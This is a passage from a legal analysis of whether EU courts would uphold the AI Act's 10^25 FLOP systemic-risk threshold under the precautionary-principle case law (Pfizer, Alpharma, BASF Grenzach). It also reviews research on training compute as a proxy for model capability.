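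This is useful evidence of how the people closest to the rules understand them, but it has little legal force. The Code is voluntary, and in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led its drafting describe themselves as independent experts appointed by the Commission. Signing the Code does not conclusively prove that a provider complies with the Act or settle how a court should review the Commission.

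Recital (g) also concerns a different task, which is how providers should look for risks in models that already have systemic-risk status. A legal challenge would concern how the EU decided which models should have that status. A provider could still argue that the Commission cannot reasonably endorse precaution for companies while rejecting it for its own decisions. The Commission might welcome that argument, because under the recital extrapolation from trends is a legitimate way to identify a risk. The recital does not settle whether such extrapolation is enough to show more than a "purely hypothetical" risk.

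### The case against

The Act appears not to mention the precautionary principle in any article or recital, which is unusual for a law on uncertain risks. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, states that precaution underpins its provisions, and the General Food Law defines the principle. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026) write in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* that EU digital legislation of the last decade does not formally invoke the principle. Gulotta, in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, proposes applying it more broadly to AI, which suggests that she considers its present role insufficient.

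However, the AI Act's omission of the precautionary principle is, on its own, a weak objection to applying the precaution cases. In *Artegodan* the court derived the principle from the treaty, and a legislature cannot avoid a general principle of EU law by leaving it out of a regulation.

The precaution cases are harder to apply to the kinds of harm the AI Act covers. The definition in the General Food Law covers harmful effects on health. The Commission's 2000 communication on the principle, quoted in European Sources Online's *The precautionary principle* (2000), refers to dangers to "the environment, human, animal or plant health". Systemic risk under the AI Act also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and Recital 110 mentions democratic processes and discriminatory content.

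Vargas and De Gregorio argue that these harms belong to a different kind of regulation. In food and medicines, companies supply data, but public agencies assess the risk with the help of scientists and decide what may go on sale. In digital policy, the companies do most of the assessment themselves, and the law measures risk by its effect on constitutional values. Deciding whether a model treats people unfairly requires a value judgment, which a laboratory test cannot provide. Carey makes a similar distinction between AI in medical equipment, where the danger is tangible, and threats to democracy, which are "more abstract, diffuse and difficult to quantify".

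Vargas and De Gregorio's account gives the Commission only limited help, because they describe the "technical threshold" for models with systemic risk as one of the Act's precautionary elements, alongside its prohibited practices. However, they do so in passing and cite an article number from a draft. Leonelli's work also weakens the contrast between AI and older fields. She stresses that science alone never determines how much risk is too much, even for pesticides, and the Commission itself has called that decision "eminently political". In a food case, the authority makes that value judgment, and the court asks whether the authority first had a sound account of what might happen.

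The Commission could also argue that classifying models by capability under Article 51 is not a precautionary measure. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a purely capability-based reading would cover any model among the most advanced, even if near-perfect safeguards made it harmless. It concludes that a model must also present systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). The Act's structure supports this reading, since a provider above the threshold can avoid systemic-risk status by showing that its model presents no systemic risks.

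A court would probably apply the precaution cases where the classification rests on dangers to health and safety, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on hospitals and power grids. It would have less reason to apply them to harm to elections or equality. This distinction may not matter much for the 10^25 threshold, because it is a single rule that the Commission would defend chiefly by citing the most severe physical dangers. The distinction would matter more if the Commission designated an individual model on the basis of disinformation alone.

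### Review as ordinary market regulation

If the court declined to apply the precaution cases, it would review the threshold as it reviews other single-market legislation. The legislature has wide discretion over political, economic and social choices, and the court asks whether a measure is manifestly inappropriate to its aim. Ebers notes in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Act's stated approach is risk-based in order to respect proportionality, but he argues that important provisions depart from that approach.

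The Court of Justice applied this approach to firearms in 2019. The Czech Republic had challenged new EU limits on semi-automatic weapons, partly because the Commission had proposed them without a full impact assessment. The court upheld the limits, finding that the legislature had enough information to judge whether they were proportionate. The case concerned public safety and a law based on Article 114, so the Commission could cite it as a closer precedent for the AI Act than a case about antibiotics.

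Ordinary review still requires some evidence. In 2006 the Court of Justice annulled an EU support scheme for cotton growers because the Council could not show that it had considered basic facts, including labour costs. A provider could use that judgment to ask what facts the legislature had when it chose the 10^25 threshold, but could not insist on a scientific risk assessment. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2026), the General Court in *Amazon* asked whether the legislature had made a manifest error in setting the criteria for large platforms, and found that it had not.

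The Commission might want the precaution cases to apply because they allow action under uncertainty, and a provider might want the same because they limit that freedom. According to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on *Pfizer* and its companion case *Alpharma*, the judges left the institutions some room for judgment but reviewed their decisions thoroughly enough to prevent "abusive reliance" on the principle.

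Precaution strengthens the Commission's defence if it has good scientific evidence on the dangers of advanced models, but if that evidence is thin, it may prefer to rely on the firearms case. Governments that want stricter rules could also invoke the precautionary principle, for instance if the Commission raised the threshold and a member state thought the change left dangerous models unsupervised. Leonelli finds that such challenges have had mixed results, because judges are reluctant to decide how much protection is enough.

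### Whether a prior assessment would be circular

Even if the precaution cases apply, the Commission can argue that they require little of it here. A provider can keep selling its model after classification, and much of the work that classification adds is finding out how dangerous the model is. If the EU had to assess that danger fully before imposing the work, it would need the information that the work is meant to produce.

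The Act's structure gives this argument some force. The Commission may learn of a model before there is a complete version to test. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, but only if the model is already classified as having systemic risk. Without that classification, the Commission would often have to rely on what the provider chose to publish.

Case law on pesticides supports the same conclusion. In *Blaise* (C-616/17), French activists on trial for damaging containers of weedkiller argued that the EU's pesticide law was not precautionary enough. According to *Fact or Fiction*, a commentary on the case, the Court of Justice held that the legislature must create rules that give authorities enough information to assess the risks to health. The court found nothing that made the law invalid, but *Fact or Fiction* criticises the court for testing only the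 law's general adequacy. The Commission could still present Article 55 as the kind of rule the court required, because it makes providers generate information that a regulator needs to take sensible precautions.

#### The triclosan case

The closest precedent comes from EU chemicals law. Triclosan is an antibacterial preservative used in some cosmetics, and BASF Grenzach was the only company that had registered it under REACH. In 2014 the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) ordered the company to carry out further studies, including a test of how quickly triclosan breaks down in natural water, a rat study of whether it harms the developing nervous system, and a study of sexual development in fish. ECHA's Board of Appeal upheld these orders, and BASF Grenzach went to the General Court, arguing among other things that ECHA had not shown that triclosan posed a risk.

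In *BASF Grenzach v ECHA* (T-125/17), the General Court (2019) rejected that argument. The judges said it rested on a "false premiss", namely that ECHA had to prove triclosan toxic to the nervous system before it could order a study to find out. Pointing to the role of precaution in REACH, they held that a potential risk was sufficient. To justify an order for more information, ECHA had to establish three things:

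- the substance poses a potential risk to human health or the environment
- it is necessary to clarify that risk
- there is a realistic possibility that the information will allow better measures to manage the risk.

Much of Article 55 could meet a similar test. Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, so there is uncertainty to clarify. Test results can also lead to better safeguards, such as having the model refuse certain requests or restricting access to some functions. The remaining issue would be whether a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a potential risk, which is much easier to show than an actual risk.

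But ECHA ordered the rat study because of evidence about triclosan itself, not merely because triclosan belonged to a large or powerful class of chemicals. Laboratory, animal and human studies suggested that the substance could reduce a thyroid hormone and so affect the brain development of offspring. Dutch and Danish authorities prepared the decision, the company commented on it, and a committee of member states agreed to it unanimously. ECHA also requested information about effects on the heart and blood vessels, but the Board of Appeal struck out that request. ECHA itself had to establish the potential risk, whereas a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must argue that the model does not pose systemic risks.

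The judgment therefore supports a lower standard of evidence for duties to investigate, but it does not remove the need for evidence. The comparison with *Artegodan* shows how the standard varies with the measure:

| Measure | Immediate effect on the company | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of slimming drugs (*Artegodan*) | Sales end | Solid and convincing evidence that raises reasonable doubts about safety or efficacy |
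| Order to test triclosan (*BASF Grenzach*) | The company pays for specified studies; sales continue | A potential risk, a need to clarify it and a realistic prospect of better risk management |
| Classification under the AI Act | The provider must test, mitigate, secure and report; sales continue | No court has decided |

#### More than a duty to investigate

A provider would answer that classification imposes much more on it than an order for three studies does. Testing a model, assessing its risks and reporting incidents produce information, but mitigating risks and protecting the model against theft change how the company designs, stores and sells its product. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about a biological AI model, describes restrictions on who can use a model as a typical mitigation. Such a restriction could defeat the purpose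 of releasing a model if the developer intends to let anyone download it.

The Code of Practice gives a sense of the burden. Before release, signatories must identify and analyse the model's systemic risks and decide whether those risks are acceptable. If not, they must add safeguards and assess the model again. They must keep monitoring the model after release and review their whole safety framework at least once a year. In recital (e), they acknowledge that this work merits "significant investment of time and resources".

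The duties for a model classified by compute also have no end point, because its training compute cannot fall and the Act contains no procedure for reassessing it. BASF Grenzach, by contrast, would have met its order once it completed its studies, which had a deadline. Duties without an end point are hard to reconcile with precaution, since the General Food Law describes precautionary measures as provisional, pending better scientific information. The Commission can also enforce the duties with fines and market restrictions.

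Cost alone is unlikely to persuade the court. The General Court accepted "significant financial burdens" on large platforms in *Amazon*, as Eunews reports. The Commission would add that any fine or market restriction requires a further decision, with separate evidence and court review. BASF Grenzach raised a similar issue over triclosan, arguing that the tests could eventually lead to a ban on cosmetics containing it, but the company still had to carry them out.

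The provider's stronger argument concerns the duties that take effect at once. A court could accept a potential risk as enough to justify testing and reporting, but require a firmer basis for compulsory mitigation and security. But it could not easily apply different standards to different parts of Article 55, because systemic-risk status triggers all the duties together. The Commission would reply that the mitigation duty is proportionate by design, since a provider whose tests reveal little danger has little to mitigate. That reply is weaker for cybersecurity, which every classified model must have.

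The circularity argument is also much stronger for a particular model than for the threshold. Nobody can fully test a model that is still in training, and its developer may be the only one able to test it thoroughly afterwards. But the threshold applies to a whole class of models. Even without Article 55, the lawmakers who settled on 10^25 in 2023 could examine the models already on the market, commission research and consult experts on whether models trained with more compute were more dangerous.

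## What Pfizer requires of a precautionary measure

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99, 11 September 2002), the Court of First Instance gave its fullest account of the research that must be done before a precautionary measure is taken. The case concerned an antibiotic that the EU banned from animal feed although its own scientific committee saw no immediate danger.

### The antibiotic and the ban

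Farmers mixed very small doses of virginiamycin into the feed of poultry, pigs and calves, which then reached slaughter weight sooner and on less food. Pfizer was the only company that made it, at a factory in Rixensart, Belgium. Farmers had used it for more than thirty years, and nobody used it as a human medicine.

The worry was that antibiotic resistance could spread from farm animals to people. Bacteria that become resistant to one antibiotic can also become resistant to others in the same family, which is called cross-resistance. Virginiamycin is in the same family, the streptogramins, as two human medicines: pristinamycin, which French doctors had prescribed for thirty years, and Synercid, a new drug that the EU had not yet authorised. Doctors seldom needed either. But some dangerous hospital infections were becoming resistant to vancomycin, their main treatment, and streptogramins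 might become the last resort. If resistance spread from animals, these drugs could fail too. Everyone in the case accepted that scientists had not yet proved that resistance spread this way (paragraph 41).

Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed from 16 January 1998, under a clause that let a member state act alone against an additive it considered dangerous. Its national veterinary laboratory reported many signs that virginiamycin favoured resistant bacteria in pigs and chickens. Some of these bacteria carried satA, a resistance gene that researchers had also found in bacteria from hospital patients in France. The laboratory conceded that there was no serious risk to public health yet, because Danish doctors did not use streptogramins, but they might need to in future.

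The Commission asked the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), a group of independent experts, for an opinion. In its opinion of 10 July 1998, SCAN largely rejected the Danish case. It found that Denmark had supplied no new evidence that resistance passed from animal bacteria to bacteria in the human gut, and that the Danish data did not justify an urgent ban. SCAN also pointed to countries where farmers and doctors had both used streptogramins. In a survey of about 1,000 samples of one bacterium resistant to other antibiotics, taken from French hospitals, 98.5% were still sensitive to the streptogramins used to treat people.

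SCAN shared the general concern about a reservoir of resistance genes in farm animals. It considered a full risk assessment impossible until someone had measured how much resistance transferred. But it was firmly convinced that any risk would not materialise during such an assessment, and very probably not for some years afterwards.

A week later, Denmark told the other member states about a new experiment in which satA had passed between closely related strains of bacteria in the guts of live rats. SCAN looked at the study in November and recorded in its minutes, without giving reasons, that it contained no new information.

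On 17 December 1998 the Council, acting on a Commission proposal, withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. Farmers could keep using them until 30 June 1999 where no national ban already existed. The Commission had to review the ban by the end of 2000 in light of new research.

Pfizer sued in January 1999. It could challenge the regulation directly because the ban had cut short its pending application for a new authorisation, which set it apart from other companies. That June, the court's president refused to suspend the ban (Court of First Instance, *Economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health*, 1999). More than three years later, the court dismissed Pfizer's action and a parallel one by another manufacturer, Alpharma (Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic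 additives*, 2002).

### The test, step by step

A hazard is anything that can do harm, however unlikely the harm. The court defined risk more narrowly, as a function of the probability that a product or process will harm something the law protects (paragraph 147). An authority must therefore assess both how likely the harm is and how serious it would be (paragraph 148). A language model that can explain how to grow a pathogen is a hazard. Its risk depends on how many people could act on the explanation and how much harm they could do.

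First, the risk must not be purely hypothetical, or "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" (paragraph 143). Pfizer had complained that the EU was in effect demanding proof of zero risk. The court agreed that this was the wrong standard, because nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed poses no danger now or in the future (paragraph 145).

The scientific data available when the authority acted must also adequately support the existence of the risk (paragraph 144). In the parallel case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance added that it would consider the facts that the institutions had or should have had at the time (paragraph 248). Later discoveries therefore cannot justify a badly supported measure or invalidate one that was sound when adopted, and an authority cannot defend a measure by saying it did not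 know of research that it should have found.

As in the 1998 case on British beef, the data need not amount to conclusive proof (paragraphs 139 to 142). The court concluded that Pfizer was wrong to demand such proof from the Council, but it did not make Pfizer prove that virginiamycin was safe. The institutions had to show two things (paragraph 165):

- that they had acted after a scientific risk assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed
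- that the assessment gave them enough information to conclude, on an objective scientific basis, that the product posed a risk.

The court required the authority to entrust this assessment to scientific experts (paragraph 157). A complete assessment identifies the hazard, describes its characteristics, estimates how far people are exposed to it, and combines these findings into an estimate of the risk (paragraph 156). For virginiamycin, estimating exposure would have included measuring how often resistant bacteria reached people through food or contact with animals. The experts' advice must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency (paragraph 159), and the authority must take account of the best available data and the latest international research (paragraph 158).

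When the data are too poor for a complete assessment, the authority must decide whether to wait for more research or act on what it has (paragraphs 160 and 161). It may act, but only on "as thorough a scientific risk assessment as possible" in the circumstances (paragraph 162). The information must be reliable enough for the authority to understand the scientific question and make an informed policy decision. A measure adopted without such information is arbitrary, and the precautionary principle cannot justify it.

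The court left the institutions to decide how much risk society should accept, which is a political choice (paragraph 151). The treaty requires them to ensure a high level of health protection, though not necessarily the highest technically possible (paragraph 152). They may consider how severe and widespread the harm would be, whether it could be reversed, whether it might appear only years later, and how concrete the risk looks on present knowledge (paragraph 153). An authority can therefore act on a small probability of a catastrophe while tolerating a larger probability of a minor harm, but it still needs scientific grounds for thinking the catastrophe is possible.

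An authority may also reject its experts' conclusions. It must first check whether their reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant (paragraph 198). If it departs from their opinion, it must give specific reasons of at least the same scientific level (paragraph 199). It can base those reasons on a further opinion from the same committee, on other evidence of at least equal weight, or on parts of the experts' analysis that it accepts. The court explained that SCAN's members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility, so they could not decide the policy (paragraph 201).

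The last requirement is proportionality. The measure must be appropriate and necessary for its aim, the authority must choose the least onerous suitable measure, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim (*Alpharma*, paragraph 324). In *Pfizer* the court called cost-benefit analysis a particular expression of this principle in cases involving risk (paragraph 410). The institutions need not assign a monetary value to every life or infection. They have wide discretion here too, and in agricultural policy the court would annul a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective (*Alpharma*, paragraph 325). The court also accepted that protecting health can justify substantial losses for particular companies.

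### How the ban survived

The Council's theory of harm involved a chain of events, and the evidence was stronger for some links than for others. Pfizer concentrated on the weaker links.

| Link in the chain | Evidence before the Council | Pfizer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Virginiamycin increases the number of resistant bacteria in farm animals | Broad scientific consensus, which SCAN shared | Offered no specific argument against it |
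| Those bacteria also resist the related human drugs | SCAN's confirmation of cross-resistance | Did not deny it |
| Resistance passes from animals to people | Laboratory experiments, the rat study and one Dutch farmer | Denied that the evidence was sufficient |
| People then suffer because treatment fails | Growing resistance to other antibiotics, especially in the United States and southern Europe | Denied that health would suffer |

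The Dutch farmer carried resistant bacteria with the same genetic fingerprint as bacteria from his poultry. SCAN had said it was wrong to generalise from one case. The Council acknowledged in the regulation that one case did not prove a general rule, but treated it as a sign that others might follow (paragraph 244). The Council typically used the opinion this way, accepting much of SCAN's analysis but, unlike SCAN, treating the remaining uncertainty as a reason to act rather than wait.

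The court found this a permissible way to depart from the advice, because the Council had given reasons and had drawn most of them from the opinion itself (paragraphs 204 and 209). At the hearing, however, the Council's lawyers had argued that nothing SCAN wrote could influence the Council's position, since SCAN advised only the Commission. The court called this mistaken, because the Council had adopted the Commission's assessment, which relied mainly on SCAN, and was bound by it (paragraph 195).

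The Council had more difficulty defending its use of the rat study, which it had cited as an important new element without a proper opinion from SCAN. The Council replied that SCAN had considered the study, but the court refused to treat the remark in the minutes as scientific advice because the Commission had made no written request, and SCAN had given no explanation and had not followed its own procedure (paragraph 274). The Council also relied on discussions in the Standing Committee, where national officials vote on the Commission's proposals. The court rejected this too, because the committee was a political body and did not publish its scientific analysis (paragraphs 283 to 287).

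Even so, the court let the Council use the study (paragraph 298). SCAN had already analysed the same kind of gene transfer in laboratory dishes and explained the limits of such experiments. Pfizer itself had criticised the earlier Danish work for lacking tests in natural conditions. The institutions therefore understood that the rat study was an indication and not proof, which is how the researchers had presented it.

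Pfizer also objected that the Council had relied on reports about antibiotic resistance in general, when a ban on one product needed evidence about that product. The court answered that the reports had only a supplementary role (paragraph 304). In any case, they dealt specifically with antibiotics in feed and cross-resistance, and several named virginiamycin (paragraph 306). A similar dispute would probably arise over AI, because much of the literature concerns advanced models in general and contains little about models above a particular amount of training compute.

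Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes three of Pfizer's arguments about the final link that failed. Pfizer said that Danish hospitals were treating the infections successfully, but the court answered that the Council had to assess the danger for the whole Community and that resistance is almost irreversible once it has spread. Pfizer also said that new antibiotics might replace streptogramins, but the court saw great value in having several drugs available. Finally, Pfizer said that the infections threatened only patients with weak immune systems, whom the court considered a legitimate group to protect. None of these answers required proof that anyone had yet died because virginiamycin had made a treatment useless.

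### *Alpharma*: acting without a committee's opinion

Alpharma made bacitracin zinc, another of the four banned antibiotics, and was its only manufacturer and largest supplier in the European Economic Area. Doctors used bacitracin zinc itself as a medicine, so the Council did not need to show cross-resistance to a related drug. But the evidence was weaker in another respect, because the institutions had never obtained SCAN's opinion on this additive's risks.

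The legislation did not oblige the Commission to consult SCAN, but the Court of First Instance held that, where the facts are particularly complex, the institutions may act without an opinion from the EU's scientific committee only in exceptional circumstances and with "adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity" (*Alpharma*, paragraph 213). The institutions had no such opinion on the product in *Alpharma*. In *Pfizer*, the court applied the same rule to a single study (paragraph 270).

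The Council still won. Segnana explains that the court allowed the institutions to rely instead on SCAN's opinions on the other antibiotics and on reliable reports from international, EU and national bodies on resistance and the use of antibiotics in feed. The court did not require the Council to wait for a report on antibiotic resistance that a working group of another EU scientific committee was due to deliver around the middle of 1999. It found no manifest error in the conclusion that bacitracin zinc posed a risk and should be kept for medical use (*Alpharma*, paragraph 313).

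*Alpharma* is therefore the more helpful precedent for an authority that has consulted no official committee. The lack of a formal opinion need not invalidate the measure if the authority can point to independent work of good enough quality on the same mechanism of harm. *Alpharma* does not support an authority that has only press reports, political pressure or its own officials' impressions. It also does not settle how closely the substitute evidence must match the measure. Bacitracin zinc was one of several antibiotics that farmers used for the same purpose, and scientists already understood in outline how resistance to such products develops.

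### Light review of substance, strict review of procedure

In cases about complex scientific facts, the EU courts mainly review whether the authority reached its decision properly, and only to a limited extent whether the decision was right.

On substance, the judges look for a manifest error of assessment, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion (paragraphs 166 and 169). An error is manifest when it is plain enough for a court to annul the decision despite the authority's wide discretion. A company must produce evidence that makes the authority's conclusion implausible, for example because a calculation is wrong, the cited study found the opposite, or the conclusion does not follow from the data. Disagreement from a respectable scientist is not enough. The authority's discretion covers the choice of policy and, to some degree, the finding of facts (paragraph 168).

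In *Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice explained that even under light review, judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant data, and can support the conclusion. The EU courts have since applied this test to scientific decisions too.

Procedure matters more because the review of substance is limited. Precaution allows the institutions to seriously harm a company's legal position on the basis of incomplete knowledge, and the court held that procedural guarantees are then even more important than usual (paragraphs 170 and 171). It singled out the institution's duty to examine all the relevant facts of a case carefully and impartially. A thorough risk assessment based on independent advice is also one of these guarantees, because it protects companies against arbitrary measures (paragraph 172).

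The duty comes from a 1991 case about an electron microscope. A Munich university had imported the microscope from Japan, and the Commission refused to exempt it from customs duty because equivalent equipment was available in Europe. The Court of Justice found the decision invalid without having to decide which microscope was better. The experts the Commission consulted lacked the technical knowledge to compare the instruments, the university had no chance to put its case to them, and the Commission did not give adequate reasons.

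A company has a right to be heard when an authority takes a decision against it, even if the relevant law lays down no procedure. In *Alpharma* the court refused to extend this right to a legislative procedure leading to a general measure, even though the regulation affected Alpharma individually (paragraph 388). On that reasoning, a provider can demand a hearing before the Commission designates its model, but it cannot complain that the legislature adopted the compute threshold without one.

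The standards also need some adjustment for different kinds of act. The ban on virginiamycin was a general regulation, but the Council adopted it under powers in an existing directive, and the Commission and its committees prepared the science. The compute threshold is itself legislation, which the courts review somewhat differently, as the Court of Justice did in *Afton* (2010), a case about a fuel additive. A decision about one model is closer to the microscope case, since the authority has one set of facts to examine and one company to hear.

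### The Commission's own rules on precaution

On 2 February 2000, while *Pfizer* was pending, the Commission published a communication explaining how it uses the precautionary principle. According to the Communication, the Commission should start with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible and that identifies the degree of uncertainty at each stage. If it then decides to act, the measure should be:

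- proportionate to the chosen level of protection
- free of discrimination, and consistent with similar measures
- based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting
- open to review as new scientific data appear
- clear about who must produce the evidence for a fuller risk assessment.

The Communication also deals with the burden of proof. For products that need authorisation before sale, such as medicines and pesticides, the law already requires companies to show that the products are safe. For other products, the Commission accepted that a particular precautionary measure could place the burden on the producer, but did not want this to become a general rule. AI models need no authorisation before sale in the EU, so a provider trying to rebut the compute presumption could cite this passage. The Commission could answer that the presumption applies to a limited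 class of models and that the provider holds most of the information about its own model.

Pfizer argued that the institutions had breached the Communication and an October 1998 draft of it. The court held that the draft was a discussion paper that could not bind anyone (paragraph 121), and that the final version appeared more than a year after the ban (paragraph 122). The court still used the Communication as evidence of the law, because the Commission had described in it both its existing practice and its plans (paragraphs 123 and 149).

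Timing no longer prevents reliance on the Commission's Communication on the precautionary principle, and the courts check whether an institution has followed its own published guidelines (paragraph 119). In 2018 the General Court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide that is dangerous to bees, because the Commission had not assessed the likely consequences of acting and of not acting. The court cited the Communication and was prepared to accept a fairly simple assessment, but the Commission could not show that it had done one.

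The Communication covers only dangers to health and the environment, and it binds the Commission but not the Parliament or the Council. A provider could therefore rely on it directly when challenging a designation, but only as a guide to the general principle when challenging the threshold.

### Whether the test has any force

The main criticism of *Pfizer* is that the court set a strict test but applied it leniently. It required expert advice, yet upheld a ban that the experts had not supported. The Council's reasons had to be at the same scientific level as SCAN's, but the court let it use passages from SCAN's opinion to support a conclusion that SCAN had rejected.

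The court's treatment of the rat study is the best evidence for this criticism. The court said the institutions could go without an opinion only in exceptional circumstances, but it excused the lack of one on this study simply because it found that they already knew enough. It identified no emergency. Almost four months passed between the formal delivery of the study and the ban, and the court noted that the Commission could have set SCAN a deadline or used an accelerated procedure (paragraph 276). It added that organisational difficulties did not excuse an incomplete assessment. In *Alpharma* the court went further and excused the absence of any opinion on the product.

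A more basic objection is that the judges checked whether the Council's reasoning was coherent and had some scientific support, but did not decide whether its view of the science was correct. Two authorities could therefore study the same data, reach opposite conclusions and both win in court. A right to coherent reasons may be of little help to a company facing a ban.

Segnana defends the approach, though he writes of the court's "leniency". He argues that when scientists cannot say whether a risk is real, the remaining question is whether society should accept it, and that elected or politically accountable bodies should decide. The requirements of form still limit abuse, because an authority must base its decision on scientific data that a court can examine, whether or not it follows its experts. Judges who chose between rival scientific opinions would be replacing an accountable authority's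 view with their own, and they have no scientific training.

This defence is more persuasive about the political choice than about the gaps in the procedure. A democratic mandate entitles the Council to be more cautious than SCAN, but it does not explain why the Commission could not ask SCAN for a second opinion. The fairly full record explains the result better. A committee had analysed most of the links in the chain, Pfizer had commented on the evidence, several public bodies had reached similar conclusions, and the possible harm was serious and hard to reverse. A second opinion would probably have repeated SCAN's criticisms of the method, which the institutions already knew.

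Later cases support that reading. The Commission lost the fipronil case because it had skipped a required step and nothing else in the file made up for it. Companies have also overturned some chemical classifications by showing that the authority left out relevant information, without having to persuade the court that the substance was harmless. A company with a rival scientific theory will usually lose under *Pfizer*, but it has a much better chance if it can point to an assessment that nobody carried out or evidence that nobody considered.

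### A checklist for judging a measure

1. What harm does the authority fear, and has it considered how likely and how serious that harm is, or only shown that it is conceivable?
2. For each link between the regulated product and the harm, what scientific data did the authority have, or should it have had, when it acted?
3. Did qualified and independent experts assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allowed, and did they publish their reasoning? If not, what reliable work took the place of their opinion?
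4. Which level of risk did the authority treat as unacceptable, and why?
5. If it departed from expert advice, did it give specific reasons of comparable scientific weight?
6. Did it compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, consider less burdensome measures, and provide for a review as knowledge improves?
7. If the act concerns one company, did the authority examine all the relevant facts, hear the company and explain its decision?
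8. Can the challenger show a missing step or a plain error, or does it only prefer a different reading of the evidence?

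## The evidence that training compute indicates capability

For years, researchers have studied the first of the two inferences behind the compute presumption, the one from compute to capability. They largely agree that more compute has produced more capable models. It is much less clear that compute can separate the most capable models from the rest at a given moment, which is what the AI Act uses it to do.

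### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured the "loss" of each, meaning the error in its predictions of the next word. They found that if developers increase a model's size and its training data in balance, the loss falls in a regular way:

loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11%. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. A developer can use them to forecast the result of a large training run from a series of smaller ones.

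*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs were associated with lower loss. It adds that compute grew about a hundred-million-fold over a decade in which language models improved greatly.

A trend over such a wide range of compute is of little use for comparing models near the threshold. The curve is smooth, with no jump at 10^25 FLOP. The formula predicts a loss only about 2% lower for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 8 × 10^24, yet the presumption covers only the first. Better training data could easily outweigh that difference.

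Loss also differs from capability. According to Erben and colleagues, compute correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. That finding could help a provider contest designation, because some of the feared harms depend on particular abilities, such as knowing how to grow a pathogen.

### The debate in 2024

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main academic case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They argued that compute was the most suitable measure then available for finding models that deserve a regulator's attention. But they wanted it used as an initial filter, leading to notification and closer study, and warned against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The AI Act goes further than they advised, because crossing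 the threshold also triggers the duty to mitigate risks.

By contrast, Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that fixed thresholds would probably fail. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that did worse on standard tests than Llama 3 8B, which was released a year later with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

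The example is less striking when measured in compute. Meta trained the small Llama on far more text, so by the usual rule of thumb it took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24. That is still a large reduction in one year. Cohere had a commercial interest in the rules for model developers, but Hooker did not reject thresholds altogether. She proposed adjusting them as models change and combining compute with other measures of risk.

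### The study for the Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran a pool of 15 outside experts in cooperation with the AI Office between September 2024 and June 2025. It published six of their studies on 14 October 2025. Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla wrote the one on compute, which carries a disclaimer that its contents are not necessarily the Commission's position.

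The study's authorship and date limit its value as a defence of the threshold. Heim had already argued for compute thresholds, and Sevilla co-founded Epoch AI, a research group that supplied much of the data. The study also appeared more than a year after the legislature adopted the Act, so under *Pfizer* and *Alpharma* it can show what lawmakers knew at the time only where it summarises older research. It matters more for decisions the Commission takes now, since the Commission could hardly claim to be unaware of a study it ordered.

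Erben and colleagues call training compute the best available proxy for a model's potential capabilities before release. Their reasons are partly practical:

- developers can estimate the figure before training begins
- outsiders can check it without seeing a company's secret methods
- it rises with cost, so a threshold falls mainly on companies with large resources.

They judge that other measures do worse in these respects. A regulator cannot test an unfinished model or count the users of an unreleased one. This supports choosing compute over the alternatives for early warning, but it does not show how accurately compute indicates capability.

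They advise regulators to use a threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of ability over the years. That advice fits the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities better than it fits a fixed number.

#### Updating the threshold

The study gives reasons both to lower and to raise the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The reasons to raise it are that society may learn to cope with an ability that was once dangerous, and that a regulator can assess only a limited number of models. On balance, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the present one covers too many models, including older ones that "likely do not pose systemic risks".

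A provider with a model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would quote that phrase. The Commission could answer that the phrase is a judgment, not a measurement, since the same paper describes the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk as "poorly understood". The paper's case for the increase depends heavily on how many models a regulator can handle.

For later changes, they consider tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. They also suggest reviews twice a year, and in the detailed chapter they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. An automatic link would update the threshold quickly but make planning difficult for developers, and companies could time their announcements to influence a scheduled review.

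Erben and colleagues also describe two developments that could make a compute threshold ineffective. Algorithms might improve faster than training runs grow, or developers might stop training larger models and instead improve existing ones with additional training that uses little compute. The second development would "invalidate compute-based governance entirely". They saw no sign of it when they wrote, but they did find that the link between capability and the compute used in the main training run had weakened.

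### Capability gained after the main training run

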